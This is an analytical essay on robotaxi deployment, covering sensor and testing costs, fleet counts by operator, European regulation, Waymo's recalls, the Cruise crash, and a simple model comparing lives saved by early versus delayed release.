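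Extra sensors are only partly a cost of the verification gap, because lidar also measures distances in the dark, which no proof about a camera network can replace. According to the IEA, Waymo's first commercial taxi had 40 sensors and cost more than $100,000, and its newer vehicles have fewer sensors and cost around $70,000. Baidu says it builds its car for less than $30,000, helped by cheap Chinese lidar. Tesla uses only cameras. If a $70,000 car lasts five years and drives 1,000 miles a week, about the current average, the whole vehicle costs 27 cents a mile, which is a rough upper limit on what the redundancy costs Waymo. Even if a perfect proof let Waymo remove a third of that cost, it would save about 9 cents a mile.

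Testing is the larger expense, but the amount depends on what a company wants to show. The California DMV requires a manufacturer to test a light vehicle for at least 50,000 autonomous miles across its intended domain before applying to deploy it. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that this minimum applies to each of two phases, with and without a safety driver, and rises to 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles. At 25 mph, 50,000 miles take 2,000 hours, or $60,000 in wages for a safety driver paid $30 an hour. Demonstrating a death rate no worse than that of human drivers takes 275 million miles, which at the same speed and wage would take 11 million hours and cost $330 million in wages alone.

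That is more than Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, spends in a year on everything except the direct cost of its services. *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that its operating expenses were $76.6 million in the third quarter of 2026. No company could repeat such a demonstration after every update, so none does. Developers spend an amount between the legal minimum and the statistical ideal, and they don't separate it from the rest of their research spending.

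Simulation makes the testing cheaper. The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports Baidu's claim that its new simulator, Apollo World, can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, about what a test car with a safety driver covers in three years. That comparison assumes the test car drives only about 90 km a day. Baidu's taxis drove about 34 million km in the third quarter, or 370,000 km a day, so the simulator adds less distance than the fleet covers. The simulator's main advantage is that engineers can choose the situations and put nobody at risk. A proof might replace some of these tests, but engineers would still need others to check its assumptions.

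### Why do the United States and China have most of the taxis?

The IEA counted about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. An AFP report in the Korea Herald places all of them in China and the United States, but the IEA's figure also includes robotaxis in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. More recent figures come from companies, registers and recalls, and they don't all measure the same thing.

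| Operator | Vehicles | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 | All driverless vehicles, recall of November 2026 |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | Robotaxis on 30 September 2026 |
| WeRide | More than 1,800 | Fleet on 31 July 2026 |
| Tesla | 1,302 | Registered in Texas on 11 November 2026 |
| Baidu | No recent count | 30 cities by October 2026 |

The Waymo figure is from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Pony.ai's is from its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and WeRide's is from 虎嗅网. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) warns that a registered vehicle may not be in service. For Baidu, 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026) gives the number of cities and the quarterly distance driven. If each Baidu taxi drives as far as a Waymo taxi, Baidu would need about 1,700 taxis to cover that distance. Even without Baidu and Tesla, the total is now about 9,000.

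Europe has almost no driverless taxi services. Pony.ai started a taxi service in Zagreb in April 2026 and began carrying invited passengers without a driver in September, which it describes as a European first. Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party, blames fragmented regulation for about a decade of failed predictions of widespread automated driving, and says the new UN rules break the deadlock. But companies put 8,000 automated taxis on the road before those rules existed. Carmakers who want to sell one model in many countries will gain more from common rules than taxi companies that open one city at a time.

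Requiring permission in advance doesn't prevent large fleets either. California requires permits from two agencies, yet Waymo has more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Herger. Chinese cities issue permits too. Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles in defined areas since 2021, and Japan has had one since 2023, but the IEA found only tests in Europe and Japan. A legal route is therefore not enough to move deployment beyond tests, though the laws alone don't show how much evidence authorities demand from companies. A city that permits 20 cars can watch them for a few months before it permits 200. Type approval is less suited to this kind of gradual expansion, because the authority has to judge a whole vehicle model before anyone can buy it.

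Labour costs, by contrast, favour western Europe over China. The IEA estimates that the driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi, so robotaxis should be most profitable where wages are high. Pony.ai says it is concentrating on European markets with high fares.

Money and home markets probably explain more. According to the IEA, Waymo, Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai dominated the business in 2025. None is European, and all are still expanding at home, where they have maps, staff and contacts with the authorities. Expansion is also expensive. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in September (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Pony.ai's taxis cover their costs in two cities, but the company lost $68.7 million on its operations in one quarter. Demand explains less, although the IEA notes that a robotaxi ride still costs more than other ride-hailing in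 both countries.

Dubai and Abu Dhabi are the best argument that approval matters. They have no large robotaxi developer of their own either, but they have commercial services, apparently because their governments wanted them. Political will can therefore bring foreign companies in early. It's still conjecture that Europe would have fleets if someone could prove a network safe, since the authorities in Dubai, California and Guangzhou had no such proof.

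### Faults that appeared on the road

Deploying without a proof has drawbacks too, and recall reports document them better than any source documents the drawbacks of waiting. Since December 2025, Waymo has recalled all or nearly all of its driverless fleet for behaviour it discovered in service.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Behaviour | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on past stopped school buses | Software update |
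| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Narrower operating domain until a final remedy |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed in freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes; failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Freeway driving halted; update for hand signals |

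Waymo owns the cars it recalled, and most of them kept carrying passengers while it changed their software or operating domain, so the recall was less drastic than the word suggests.

The school-bus fault shows how an update can introduce a danger. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that this feature did not conflict with the stopping rule until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what others intend to do. Some cars then stopped for a bus, classified themselves as blocking it, and drove past. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. It updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

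The rule "once stopped for a school bus, stay stopped until the arm is in and the lights are off" doesn't require a definition of a bus in pixels. In the cases the recall describes, the cars had already reacted to the bus, so a guard with this rule could have kept them stopped, much as a rule about keeping an object's past positions could have helped in Tempe. Preventing these violations didn't require verifying a perception network, but developers did need to recheck the old feature after changing the predictions. Waymo's tests before the release evidently missed the interaction between the two.

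Perception errors and human mistakes caused problems after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account and notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus. In November, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked, since most of the violations happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

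Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost far more after a single crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. Its software then mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet, when it should have stayed still. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October because its vehicles were "not safe for public operation" (quoted in Hawkins, 2023, *California DMV suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit 'effective immediately'*). The California State Assembly confirms in a background paper that Cruise lost its permits for deployment and for testing without a human operator. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars.

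The fault was serious, but it was only one of the reasons for Cruise's end. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, and Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. But even if Cruise had told the truth and handled the crash well, it would still have had to explain why its car moved with a person underneath.

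### Lives lost to delay and to early release

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), the RAND study that Waymo cites, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves weighed these dangers against those of waiting. They compared releasing cars that were only 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until cars were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, early release nearly always saved more lives, and the difference could exceed half a million over several decades. The study assumed that the early release would happen in 2020, so its forecast is out of date, but we can still test the assumptions behind its reasoning with a much simpler model.

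Suppose 40,000 people a year die on American roads, about as many as now, and self-driving cars take over another 2% of all driving each year after release. The cars are 10% safer than human drivers for the next ten years and 75% safer after that, whether or not anyone releases them early. The table shows how many lives each policy saves over 20 years.

| Assumption | Release now | Wait ten years |
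|---|---|---|
| As described | 97,400 | 33,000 |
| After waiting, the cars at once reach the share they would have had | 97,400 | 93,000 |
| Early cars are 10% more dangerous than humans for ten years | 88,600 | 33,000 |
| A backlash bans early cars from year 6 to year 15, and growth restarts from zero | 10,200 | 33,000 |

Under the original assumptions, early release saves 64,400 more lives, but only 4,400 of those are saved in the first ten years, when the cars are slightly safer than human drivers. The other 60,000 come from the head start, because far more people are using the cars by the time they become much safer. Early release would therefore save more lives overall even if the first cars were more dangerous than human drivers. That result is a reason to doubt the arithmetic as a guide to policy, because the early cars would then cause 4,400 additional deaths, and the people who die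 would not be the ones who benefit later.

The model also leaves out what the cars learn from driving. RAND assumed that they improve faster when more of them are on the road, which further favours early release. The possibility of a long ban favours waiting. After the Cruise crash, California suspended one company while Waymo went on expanding in the same city. That one serious failure didn't stop the industry, but a bad software update that killed several people in a week might.

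Waymo's crash record allows a more current estimate, at least for one fleet. El Español gives its rate as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. If that comparison is right and humans would otherwise have driven the same miles, Waymo's taxis prevent about 12 injury crashes in a week of 4 million miles. In San Diego, a fleet of perhaps 50 cars that started two months late would have prevented one or two more by starting on time. Deaths are much rarer. Human drivers would cause about two in a year of Waymo's current mileage, so taking the whole fleet off the road for a year would add at most about two deaths, even if its cars never killed anyone. If Waymo reaches the 20,000 cars it reportedly plans for the end of 2027 and each drives as far as its cars do now, that maximum would be about 11 a year.
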